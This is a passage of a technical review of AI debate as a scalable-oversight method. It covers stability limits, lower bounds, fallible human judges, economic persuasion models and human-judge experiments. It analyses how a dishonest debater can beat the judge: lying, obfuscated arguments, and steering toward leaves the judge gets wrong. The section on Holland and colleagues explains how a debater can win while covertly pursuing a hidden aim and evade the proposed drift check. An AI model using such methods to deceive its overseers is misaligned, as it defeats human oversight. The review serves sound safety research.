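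If Alice marks only 50 papers true, a single false mark can change the result, and Bob has no better strategy than picking one of the 50 at random. If the claim requires all 99 sub-claims to be true (a logical AND), ρ is 99, and the protocol needs about three times as many judgements as checking every leaf once.

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice must mark at least 66 papers true. If exactly 50 papers support her claim, the claim is true, but she loses. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that we should distrust a conclusion that a single fallible judgement could overturn. That is reasonable advice about evidence, but it means an honest Alice loses some debates in which she is right. The parties can raise the limit to admit closer majorities, but this requires more runs.

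Even a modest ρ requires many runs when a debate is deep. With ρ = 66/17 and ten rounds, 95 per cent certainty takes about 2.3 million runs. That is far fewer than the roughly 9 × 10^19 leaves in the full tree, but few projects could pay for 2.3 million human judgements.

### Honesty against every opponent

Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. This is exactly true for Alice when she has a suitable argument, since honesty then wins every time. For Bob, it is true only approximately and after enough runs. In a single run, if Bob knew which mark was false, he would do better to pick it than to choose at random. But choosing at random requires no knowledge of Alice's strategy, and with repetition it catches any lie almost surely. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast,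 Bob needs a different reply to each strategy Alice might use.

The new guarantee also holds in the worst case, meaning for every individual question. Under the average-case guarantee, Alice could always be wrong about one rare kind of question and still earn almost the full reward. Under the new one, the guaranteed rate at which Bob catches her is the same for those questions as for any others.

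### No better protocol for an oracle judge

According to Li and colleagues' lower bound, other protocols cannot do much better as long as they treat the judge as an oracle. The bound applies to a tree of sub-claims of depth d in which every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves contain the same question. If the checker asks the oracle m questions, there is another set of leaf answers that reverses the top claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. This holds even though the checker can see the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help and may question Alice freely.

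The proof uses the liar's side of the hide-and-seek game. The checker looks at each leaf with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m. At every split, some sensitive block has at most 1/ρ of the total probability below that split. Following these blocks down d levels gives a set of leaves with at most 1/ρ^d of the overall total. Reversing the answers to those leaves reverses the top claim, and the checker notices only if it looks at one of them.

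For three rounds with ρ = 66/17, a checker that always accepts true claims and accepts false ones at most 5 per cent of the time must ask at least 56 questions. The protocol uses 174, so a better design could reduce that number by at most about two thirds.

Doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge answers at most one question, is consistent with this result because the bound also counts Bob's own queries to the oracle. Bob may have to check every leaf to find the one to show the judge.

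A better protocol would therefore have to assume something more about the judge. Chen and colleagues show that one query is enough if a low-degree polynomial describes all of the oracle's answers. Alice commits to a polynomial for the answers she used. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so if any of her answers is false, her polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, and querying the oracle at a random point will very likely reveal the difference. This can work for a database, because a standard method extends its entries to such a polynomial. It is hard to see how it could work for a person, because a random point will usually not correspond to a question they could answer.

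Li and colleagues also think it implausible that a protocol could use the inner workings of human judgement the way it might use a program's code. They leave open whether some weaker assumption would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's computing power.

### Which arguments fail

A mathematical proof in which every step is necessary is an AND of its steps, so a proof with 1,024 steps has ρ = 1,024. Splitting it in half ten times doesn't help, because each split has ρ = 2 and 2^10 = 1,024. Catching a false proof with 95 per cent probability takes about 3,000 runs, so checking every step would be quicker. A contract that is sound only if no clause is faulty has the same structure, as does a program that is secure only if no function has a flaw. The claim that a proof is wrong is easy to debate, because Alice can mark one step as false and Bob only has to inspect that step,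 which makes ρ = 1.

*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020) points out that if each step has a one in 1,000 chance of error, a proof with more than 700 steps probably contains an error. It argues that people can still be justifiably confident in long proofs, because many different paths of reasoning connect the claims in them. Extra paths protect against accidental errors, but they protect less against a liar who chooses where to put the errors. Suppose Alice offers three separate 1,000-step proofs of a false theorem, any one of which would be enough if it were correct. She needs one false step in each, or three in 3,000, so ρ is still 1,000.

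Independent evidence for each step has a similar weakness. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, reported a proof that a majority vote over the evidence gives a stable version of an argument whenever enough independent evidence supports each question the judge might have to answer. But the proof relied on the original definition of stability. Under the corrected one, the vote does not stabilize an argument that needs every step to be true. If each of 100 necessary steps has nine pieces of evidence, a liar has to falsify five of the 900 pieces, all for the same step. Bob's chance of picking one of them is 1 in 180, lower than the 1 in 100 he had without the extra evidence.

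Arguments that draw directly on many partly independent sources do better. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares stability to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. A review that passes this test easily is likely to have a low ρ.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that she did not think prover-estimator debate solved the examples in her 2020 report. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, and the protocol still rejects honest arguments if they are unstable. The later protocol doesn't change this, since it covers the same class of arguments.

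How much this matters depends on how often people and models can find stable arguments for what they know, which nobody has measured. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have succeeded if they had used more independent lines of evidence. She also gave a likely counterexample. A model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may know what a sentence means but have no short, stable argument for its reading. Jacob Pfau proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. The answer would depend on a sense of which proofs are natural, and he could not say what independent evidence for that would look like.

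## What a judge's mistakes do to the proofs

The proofs about debate protocols treat the judge's answer to a leaf question as correct by definition, but real judges get some of these questions wrong. The harm depends on whether the mistakes recur, where they occur in the decomposition, and who chooses the leaf question.

### What the theorems call correct

In Li and colleagues' decompositions, the agreed rule determines the verdict on the original claim from the judge's leaf answers, whether or not those answers are right. The theorems therefore guarantee a win for the side the judge would favour after answering every leaf, which may not be the true side.

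Buhl and colleagues use M for a process that expands every argument and asks simulated human judges about every path, which would take far too much computation to run. They say a developer must show both that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true. The proofs about debate protocols support only the first claim.

M can give a false answer even when the judge gets every leaf right. Buhl and colleagues point out that Alice might define a term differently in different sub-claims. For example, she could show that an effect is "significant" in the statistical sense, then rely on a second sub-claim about "significant" effects that is true only of effects large enough to matter. A judge who sees one leaf at a time would accept both. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate cannot.

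A fallible judge's rulings may also fail to determine a single answer. Suppose Alice can break down the claim that her statistical assumption is justified in two ways, by surveying the literature or by testing the data. A judge who made no mistakes would reach the same answer either way. A judge who misreads some of the papers may conclude from the survey that the assumption is justified and from the tests that it is not. Alice can then defend either answer by choosing the breakdown that supports it.

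The error calculations below are new. They apply the rules of Li and colleagues' protocol to a judge who makes mistakes, a case their paper does not work out.

### Mistakes that vary from one reading to the next

In the research-paper debate with three rounds and 66 true marks out of 99 in each round, Alice must win all 174 runs. If the judge has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting each leaf wrong, an honest Alice with a true claim wins every run with probability 0.99^174, or about 17 per cent, so she loses the debate about 83 per cent of the time.

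These mistakes raise a lying Alice's chance of losing the debate from about 95 per cent to about 99 per cent. They occasionally save her after Bob has caught her, but more often they make her lose a run she would have won. Random error therefore harms completeness rather than soundness, because one misreading is enough to defeat an honest Alice.

One solution is for the judge to read each leaf five times and take the majority. If the readings are independent, the error rate per leaf falls from 1 per cent to about one in 100,000. An honest Alice then loses only about 0.2 per cent of debates, but the judge gives 870 readings instead of 174. Another solution is to keep single readings and let Alice lose some runs. If she loses the debate only when she loses at least 13 of 750 runs, an honest Alice loses less than 5 per cent of the time, and a lying Alice wins less than 5 per cent of the time.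 However, the parties must know the judge's error rate to set that threshold.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent observations, shows how many readings are enough in general. If each reading is right with probability 1/2 + γ, the majority of r readings is wrong with probability at most e^(−2γ²r). To get N leaves all right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

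r ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2γ²).

The number of readings needed per leaf grows only with the logarithm of the number of leaves, but with the inverse square of the judge's margin over guessing. For a 95 per cent chance of judging all of 174 leaves correctly, 47 readings per leaf are enough if the judge is right 80 per cent of the time. The bound gives 409 readings at 60 per cent and about 41,000 at 51 per cent. It is higher than necessary when the judge is already accurate. At 99 per cent it gives 17 readings, although five are enough.

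Bob can steer the debate toward the leaves that are hardest to judge. If the judge is right 99 per cent of the time on most leaves but only 60 per cent on a few, Bob can aim for one of those few in every run. The number of readings must therefore be large enough for the hardest leaf he can reach.

If the judge is right less than 50 per cent of the time on some leaf, the error is systematic, and taking the majority of repeated readings makes the wrong answer more likely. For example, if the judge is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five readings is right only 32 per cent of the time, and that figure falls towards zero with more readings.

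### Mistakes that recur

Suppose one of the papers recruited its participants in an unusual but valid way, and the judge believes only random sampling is acceptable. The judge will reject this paper for the same reason every time they read it.

If Alice truthfully marks the paper as sound, Bob can beat her by picking the sub-claims that lead to it. The judge then wrongly rejects the paper, and Alice loses in the first run. One misjudged leaf among 970,299 is enough, even though her original claim is true and has a comfortable majority at every level.

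In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob is supposed to choose at random, but a dishonest Bob can choose however he likes. If software made the random choice for him, his chance of reaching this leaf would be one in 287,496 per run, and about 0.06 per cent over 174 runs.

Alice can also predict the judge's mistake and mark the paper false. The claim above it then has 65 true marks instead of 66. That is still a majority, so she can leave her other marks unchanged, and she wins wherever Bob takes the debate. But this requires a higher limit on sensitivity. With 65 true marks, the fractional block sensitivity is 65/16, or about 4.06, which is just above the limit of 4 used earlier. A limit of 5 would let her concede up to four of the 66 papers.

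In the theorems, the "honest" Alice predicts the judge, since her queries to the oracle stand for such predictions. Buhl and colleagues instead define honesty as giving correct answers. The definitions agree as long as the judge is right, but when the judge keeps making the same error, training favours the debater who goes along with it.

A judge's mistaken belief can also affect the verdict without being debated. Irving and colleagues note that a debate follows only one path, and that Bob's argument may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Neither debater has a reason to dispute those premises, so the debate may never reach the evidence for them.

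### How many wrong leaves change the answer

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could cope with an oracle that errs on an arbitrary, limited-size set of questions, or with one that makes arbitrary errors on a randomly chosen set. These cases are very different for a decomposition by majority vote.

Suppose that every true claim in the tree has 66 true sub-claims out of 99, at each of the three levels. To make the original claim come out false, the judge's mistakes must overturn at least 17 of its 66 true sub-claims. Overturning each of those 17 requires overturning at least 17 of its own true sub-claims, and each of these requires at least 17 wrong leaves. The judge must therefore get at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 leaves wrong, which is about 0.5 per cent of all the leaves.

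Mistakes do much less damage when they are scattered at random, with no relation to the structure of the argument. Suppose the judge gets 10 per cent of the leaves wrong in this way, about 97,000 in all. A true claim just above the leaves then has at most a one in 5,000 chance of coming out false. A true claim one level higher comes out false only if at least 17 such failures occur under it, and the chance of that is below one in 10^47. Even with 20 per cent of leaves wrong, the original claim almost certainly comes out true.

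| Decomposition | Where the judge is wrong | Wrong leaves | Share of leaves | Answer implied for a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority at each level | Scattered at random | about 97,000 | 10% | True |
| Majority at each level | 17 true sub-claims overturned wherever a claim flips | 4,913 | 0.5% | False, by one vote at each level |
| Majority at each level | 33 true sub-claims overturned wherever a claim flips | 35,937 | 3.7% | False, by 66 to 33 at each level |
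| All sub-claims must be true | Any single leaf | 1 | 0.0001% | False |

A judge who is right 99.5 per cent of the time can imply the wrong answer while a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time implies the right one. The overall error rate therefore does not show whether a judge implies the right answer.

With the 4,913 badly placed errors, a truthful Alice is in the same position as a liar. Even a Bob who chooses at random reaches a leaf that contradicts her in 1.7 per cent of runs, so over 174 runs she has about a 95 per cent chance of being contradicted at least once and losing. An Alice who argues for the false answer also fails. If she follows the judge's answers, she can mark only 50 of the 99 top sub-claims false, which gives her argument a sensitivity of 50, well above the limit of 4. To pass, she needs the judge's answers to support 66 false marks at every level. If false claims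 have the mirror image of the true claims' structure, this takes 33 × 33 × 33 = 35,937 wrong leaves. The limit on sensitivity therefore gives some protection against systematic error, because between 4,913 and 35,937 wrong leaves the protocol tends to reject both answers instead of accepting the false one.

The same limit can also reject a true answer that the judge's errors have not overturned. If the judge errs at random on 10 per cent of leaves, a typical true claim just above the leaves has about 63 leaves that the judge calls true, including some that are false. But a truthful set of marks leads to 4,356 such claims, and the weakest probably has only about 52. Bob can steer the debate to that claim, where Alice exceeds the limit if she marks the leaves as the judge would answer them. M would still give the right answer, but Alice could not win with this decomposition.

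When a claim requires every sub-claim to be true, a single mistake by the judge makes a true claim come out false. If the judge had an independent one in a million chance of getting each of the 970,299 leaves wrong, there would be a 62 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The judge is much less likely to accept a false claim of this kind if it has many false leaves, because the judge would have to miss all of them.

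Chen and colleagues require that a small fraction of wrong answers not change the result, even in procedures where one answer determines what to ask next. If a literature review wrongly excludes a study, for instance, nobody asks the later questions about it. Chen and colleagues count the exclusion as one wrong answer and take the changed list of questions as the new starting point. The majority tree gives the same result even if any 4,912 of its leaves are wrong, but a single wrong leaf can change the result of the tree that needs every leaf to be true.

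A judge's errors can fall in damaging places even if nobody chooses where they go. If a judge wrongly rejects a research method, every sound paper that uses it counts as false, and those papers may well support the same claim. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research on making AI systems behave as intended contains many "fuzzy" tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its forum version adds that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Splitting a claim into 99 papers therefore doesn't guarantee 99 independent judgements. If the judge applies the same mistaken rule to 17 of the supporting papers, that single error can overturn the majority.

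### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

A judge's average accuracy is the share of right answers over some distribution of questions. Its worst-case accuracy is its accuracy on the hardest question the debate can reach.

In the majority tree, if Bob chooses at random as recommended, the judge's error rate on the questions it actually answers stays fairly close to its average rate over the whole tree. Bob picks only among sub-claims that Alice marked true, so he reaches each of 66³ leaves with equal probability. Each of those leaves is 3.375 times as likely to come up as in a random draw from the whole tree, so the error rate on the questions the judge answers is at most 3.375 times the average. For the 4,913 badly placed leaves, it rises from 0.5 per cent to 1.7 per cent. If Bob ignores the recommended probabilities, he can raise it to 100 per cent by going every time to one leaf that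 the judge gets wrong.

Alice has a similar power because she chooses the decomposition. If she finds one where every leaf Bob could pick falls in an area the judge misunderstands, random selection gives no protection, even if the judge is excellent on every other subject.

The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes this as a difference between a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, and the distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Debaters may concentrate on strange questions that make up a tiny fraction of the natural distribution, so a judge who is nearly always right on ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the strange ones.

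A comment on the post gives an extreme example involving a debate about one particular computer program and an oracle that reports whether any given program will ever stop. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on the program being debated, so the oracle could get all of those wrong and still be right about almost all programs.

Irving and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a small experiment in 2018. Their judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Given random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. In the debates, a search program played both an honest debater and a liar who had to name a false digit in advance, and the two took turns revealing pixels. The honest side won on 88.9 per cent of images, so debate helped overall, but the successful lies clustered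 on the digits 8 and 9. For example, the liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so the honest debater could not show the gap where an 8 would have had a line.

Developers can collect the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, but estimating the judge's accuracy on them is harder because many have no known answer. Replying to the same commenter, the post's author suggested that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers. If further training then leads the debaters to a new kind of leaf that the judge gets wrong, the estimate will no longer apply, because it was based on the questions they brought before.

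## Models of a judge who can be persuaded

A judge who answers one small question at the end of a debate can get it wrong, and one who weighs the whole exchange can also favour the side that argues better. Economists have modelled the second kind of judge since at least the 1980s, and their results show what the judge must be able to do for the true side to win.

### Rhetoric added to evidence

Here is a simple model, meant only as an illustration. Let r₁ be the rhetorical force of the true side and r₂ that of the false side. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the judge picks the true side are

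a + b(r₁ − r₂).

Here a is the true side's advantage when both sides argue equally well, and b, which is positive, measures how strongly rhetoric moves the judge. Equal rhetoric cancels whatever its strength, so if a = 0.8, the true side wins 69 per cent of the time. If the false side's rhetoric is stronger, with b(r₂ − r₁) = 0.35, the log-odds of the true side winning fall from 0.8 to 0.45, and its chance of winning falls to 61 per cent. The false side is more likely to win exactly when b(r₂ − r₁) > a, which in this example means when b(r₂ − r₁) exceeds 0.8.

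Two copies of one model are equally skilled debaters, but r₁ and r₂ can still differ because some false claims are easier to make persuasive than the truth.

A majority vote among independent judges raises the true side's chance of winning if each judge is more likely to pick the true side, and lowers it if each is more likely to pick the false side. The same holds for repeated readings of a leaf.

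Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive a formula of this shape for a court that hears two opposing parties. Their court updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and responds to the ratio between the two sides' evidence, raised to a power μ. Each side's evidence depends on its effort and on whether the truth favours it. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, so b corresponds to μ and r to the logarithm of effective effort. The constant a combines the court's initial bias with the true side's advantage in finding evidence.

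If μ is 1 and the court has no bias, a = 0.8 means the same effort produces 2.2 times as much evidence for the true side. Extra rhetoric worth 0.35 then corresponds to 42 per cent more effort, and the false side is more likely to win once it makes more than 2.2 times the true side's effort. A larger μ does not change this threshold for an unbiased court, because it magnifies the effects of truth and effort equally.

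The court in this model takes evidence at face value, without considering how much each side spent to produce it. The percentages also assume that the court picks each side with a probability equal to its belief that the side is right. If it always picked the side it found more likely, extra rhetoric worth 0.35 would not change the verdict, and anything above 0.8 would win every time. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, similarly conclude that whether a lawsuit's outcome is just depends on how decisive effort is compared with true fault.

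### Interested parties with checkable facts

A more sophisticated judge would ask why a debater mentioned one fact and left out another. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study advisers who give a decision-maker verifiable information. They find that a decision-maker who understands the advisers' motives and knows which facts matter may not need competing advisers.

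For example, suppose Alice alone decides which of the 99 papers in the research-paper debate to show, and she can prove what each one found. A judge who knows that there are 99 papers, and that Alice wants a yes, can assume that every paper she withholds is unfavourable to her. Her best response is to show every paper that supports her, so the judge learns the true count without Bob. But if the judge considers only the papers she shows, Alice can show ten favourable ones and hide the rest.

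Bob can correct this by showing the papers she hid. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition for full disclosure as being that at least one party wants the facts known, whatever they are. A zero-sum debate over a yes-or-no question fits this condition well, since a correct verdict always benefits one of the debaters.

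The judge must still be able to verify the facts, take in all the relevant ones and draw the right conclusion from them. Vaccari (2023) notes that relying on interested parties works when they are well informed and would lose more than they gain by misreporting. A language model can write a false sentence as easily as a true one, so the rules have to put a lying debater at a disadvantage, for instance by marking which quotations are genuine.

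Competition between the parties does not reveal a fact that they all want to hide. Suppose two companies sell similar drugs with the same side effect. Each will point out the other drug's separate faults, but neither gains from mentioning the shared one, so a doctor who doesn't know to ask about it will not hear of it from them.

### When the judge can hear only two arguments

Often there is no time to present all the facts. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, look for the best rules when the judge can hear only two arguments. In their model, five equally important facts bear on a question. Each favours either Alice or Bob, so there are 32 possible cases. Whoever has at least three facts in their favour should win. The debaters know all five facts, but the judge knows none. Debaters cannot lie and can cite only facts in their own favour.

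Suppose first that Alice speaks alone. If any two favourable facts are enough for her to win, the judge is wrong in all ten cases where she has exactly two. The judge does better by putting facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and requiring two favourable facts from the same group. Alice can always do this if she has at least three favourable facts, so she always wins when she should, and she wins wrongly in only four cases.

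If Alice and Bob each present one argument at the same time, the best rule produces five errors on average. If Alice speaks first and Bob replies, the minimum is three. One rule that achieves it is:

| Alice cites | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

A judge who only counted arguments would see one on each side in 30 of the 32 cases and have to guess. To do better, the judge has to follow this odd-looking rule exactly, giving a reply more or less weight depending on which argument it answers. Even then, the true side sometimes loses. For example, Alice should win if facts 1, 3 and 5 favour her, but she loses because Bob can answer fact 1 with fact 2, and fact 3 or 5 with fact 4.

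Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people already judge replies in this way. They asked 38 students to choose the best reply to evidence that education had worsened in Bangkok. The options were equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels, and half the students chose Manila, the closest to Bangkok. A debater who cites a more distant city seems to admit that education has worsened in Manila too.

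However, the rules that people can easily state are less accurate. If the rule can mention only "Far East" and "non-Far East" cities, the best rule for a debate with one argument and one reply produces seven errors. A rule that lets a single speaker win, with no reply, by citing two cities from the same group produces only four. In this model, a judge who can apply only simple rules does better hearing one speaker than hearing a debate.

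All the errors disappear if Alice is allowed to make claims that could be false. She claims that three particular facts favour her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them favours him. If she has three such facts, Bob cannot refute any of her claims. If she has fewer, at least one claim is false, and Bob can show this. The judge checks only one fact. This is a small-scale form of cross-examination, and it works because Alice must commit to more claims than the judge can check.

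### Debates that reveal features of the world

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduced feature debates, in which facts need not be equally important. A world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. Both debaters see the whole world. Each names an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge forms a final estimate of the quantity, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

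The judge has to start with correct probabilities for the possible worlds, update them correctly and take in all 2N features. The judge can also check one feature, and Kovařík and Carey assume that the threat of a check and a penalty deters lying. The judge doesn't need to work out why a debater chose a particular feature.

Under these assumptions, the true side wins if the answer depends on at most N features, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the final answer can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this kind of debate can go wrong.

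- **One side needs more arguments.** Suppose Alice's claim requires 20 independent features to equal 1, each has an even chance of doing so, and all 20 do. With N = 10, she reveals ten of them while Bob reveals irrelevant ones. The judge then gives her true claim a probability of one in 1,024.
- **The judge keeps changing sides.** If the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, each new 1 reverses it. A judge who expects few 1s can be confident after every round and change sides after the next.
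- **One side stalls.** Bob reveals an unlikely problem, and Alice must spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fact that resolves it. In some questions a single problem takes many turns to explain away, and the judge's patience runs out first.

Debates go better when each feature is independent evidence for or against a claim. As in the rhetoric model, the judge's log-odds are then the starting log-odds plus the strength of each piece of evidence. Each debater reveals the strongest pieces on their side, and the order of speaking makes no difference.

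Even so, the judge sees only the strongest evidence from each side. Suppose the starting odds are even and N = 3. Alice has 20 pieces of evidence that each add 0.3 to the log-odds that she is right, and Bob has three that each subtract 1. Together they give log-odds of 6 − 3 = 3, or a 95 per cent probability that Alice is right. The judge sees only three pieces from each side, which give log-odds of 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, or a probability of 11 per cent. Li and colleagues' protocol does well with claims that rest on many sources because Alice can make a claim about every source at once, whereas here she can only show them one by one.

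The judge doesn't need to hear everything if the importance of features falls quickly. In one version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. With 100 arguments per side, the error stays below a thousandth of the largest possible difference in the answer.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the truth. If reversing the speaking order makes a large difference to the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from tracking truth. A small difference is less informative, because in the example with 20 weak pieces of evidence, order has no effect and the judge is still badly wrong.

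They leave biased judges for later work, but in the independent-evidence case a wrong starting belief would shift the final log-odds by a fixed amount, just as a change in a does, so enough good evidence can overcome it. A debater who finds what Kovařík and Carey call a "bug" in the human judge could do more damage, and even bribes and threats could work if the judge believed them.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

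Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis because they assume that an opponent will expose any lie and the judge will punish it. Irving and colleagues rely on the same idea when they propose that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The PSPACE theorem supports this proposal if the judge makes no mistakes and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

"AI safety via debate" also reports that lying was extremely difficult in an informal game. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about which it is, and may each reveal one pixel to a judge who cannot see the photograph. Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below it. Each further lie has to fit more of the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it.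 If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could expose her by revealing that pixel, so a debater who leaves such a claim unchallenged in effect accepts it.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest side's win rate fell from 88.9 to 74.4 per cent with six pixels, and from 85.2 to 59.7 per cent with four, when the liar no longer had to commit to a false digit in advance and could win if the judge chose any wrong digit. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any, so these results concern selective evidence more than outright lies.

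The claim depends on Irving and colleagues' assumption, as Michael and colleagues explain it, that judges automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. Under this rule, the best debaters never lie if lies are easier to refute than the truth. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a related result by Lipman and Seppi from 1995. If false statements are severely punished, even a limited ability to prove things can support an equilibrium in which the listener believes a party unless someone refutes that party.

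The rhetoric model can be used to calculate how reliably the judge must recognise a refutation to deter lying. With a = 0.8 and equal rhetoric, the false side wins 31 per cent of the time. Suppose a lie adds 1.6 to its rhetoric, which would raise its chance to 69 per cent. Suppose also that the opponent always exposes the lie, and that the judge recognises the exposure with probability q and then votes against the liar. The liar wins with probability 0.69 × (1 − q), so lying improves the false side's chance of winning if q is below about 55 per cent. If the lie were certain to win unless the judge recognised the exposure, lying would improve that chance for any q below 69 per cent.

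A dishonest debater can also exploit automatic punishment. Bob can accuse an honest Alice of lying, and if the judge wrongly accepts such accusations 30 per cent of the time, her chance of winning falls from 69 to 48 per cent. A harsh penalty therefore helps only if the judge can tell a real refutation from a false one.

People may also find it unnatural for one exposed flaw to decide the debate, as Irving and colleagues want, since competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. The rule is also too strict for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, where one bad piece may hardly matter. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high, but they add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. However good the judge is,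 the opponent must first find the lie, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

### Winning arguments that serve another aim

A debater can also win honestly while pursuing a second aim. Holland and colleagues model a debater who considers only strategies that keep the chance of winning above some level, and picks the one that best serves a hidden objective. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it proves its case with evidence that points that way.

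They measure how much the debate reveals about a hidden hypothesis Q that the judge doesn't need to assess. If X is the question and V is everything the judge sees, the measure is the mutual information

I(Q; V | X) = H(Q | X) − H(Q | V, X),

where H is uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no hypothesis with even odds has an uncertainty of one bit. If the debate leaves the judge 75 per cent sure of the right answer, it has revealed about 0.19 bits.

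Holland and colleagues apply this to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each step and Bob challenges any that is too far off. Alice, who knows whether Q is true, adds a small amount Δ to every probability if it is and subtracts Δ if it isn't. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the protocol's precision parameter, her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes. For d = 150, she can shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points.

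Each step reveals very little about Q, roughly in proportion to Δ². But the shift is always in the same direction, so over T steps it adds up in proportion to T, while the random variation in the results grows only as the square root of T. The total revealed therefore grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a substantial share of the original uncertainty about Q. Suppose every step has an even chance of producing a 1, Q has even odds and Δ is 0.0004. An observer who knows the true probabilities and Alice's method could guess Q correctly 79 per cent of the time after a million steps, and 99 per cent after ten million.

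The theorem concerns leaked information, which is not necessarily harmful. The judge might be glad to learn about the maintenance. In a footnote, Holland and colleagues mention a measure closer to manipulation, namely how near the judge's beliefs come to a target the debater has chosen. Their theorem also assumes that the judge sees the full record of results, but the protocol only requires the judge to examine a disputed step. The leak therefore matters most if someone else, such as an auditor or another AI system, reads the record.

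Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge a steady drift as well as a single bad probability. The judge re-estimates the last W steps and checks whether Alice's deviations add up to more than chance would explain. This detects constant shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, because they add up over the W steps while random errors tend to cancel. An Alice who makes such shifts wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5.

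To catch a shift of 0.0004 with d = 150, the check needs W to be at least 278. With the paper's base-two logarithms, the judge would then need almost 18 billion judgements, compared with 28.7 million for a single disputed step. Smaller shifts still get through, and what they reveal can grow in proportion to T/W. To keep that amount fixed in longer debates, W must grow as fast as T, so the judge's work grows with the length of the computation, which doubly-efficient debate was designed to avoid.

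Holland and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied. Alice could evade the check by raising the odd-numbered probabilities and lowering the even-numbered ones when Q is true, and doing the reverse when Q is false. Her deviations would then cancel over any even number of steps, but an observer who knew the pattern would learn just as much.

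## What experiments with human judges show

In the rhetoric model, the true side usually wins if its advantage under equal rhetoric outweighs any extra rhetorical force the false side has. Researchers can't derive the size of either quantity for real people from theory, so they have tried to measure both by having people judge debates on questions with known answers.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people hard multiple-choice questions about stories they had only enough time to skim, and gave some of them an argument for each of two answers. The arguments did not help, and a follow-up experiment that added a round of counter-arguments found no benefit either.

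Michael and colleagues then showed the judge only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted, and let the debates run for more rounds than in the earlier experiments. With human debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Both changes were made at once, so it is unclear which of them made debate useful.

### Judges who already have an opinion

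Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had opinions on the topic being debated. For their COVID-19 experiment, they recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Two copies of the OpenAI model GPT-4o argued over specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The judge could question both copies over three rounds, and gave an answer before and after the debate.

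The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent in 448 debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in 448 consultancies. Across these claims and others about climate change, judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

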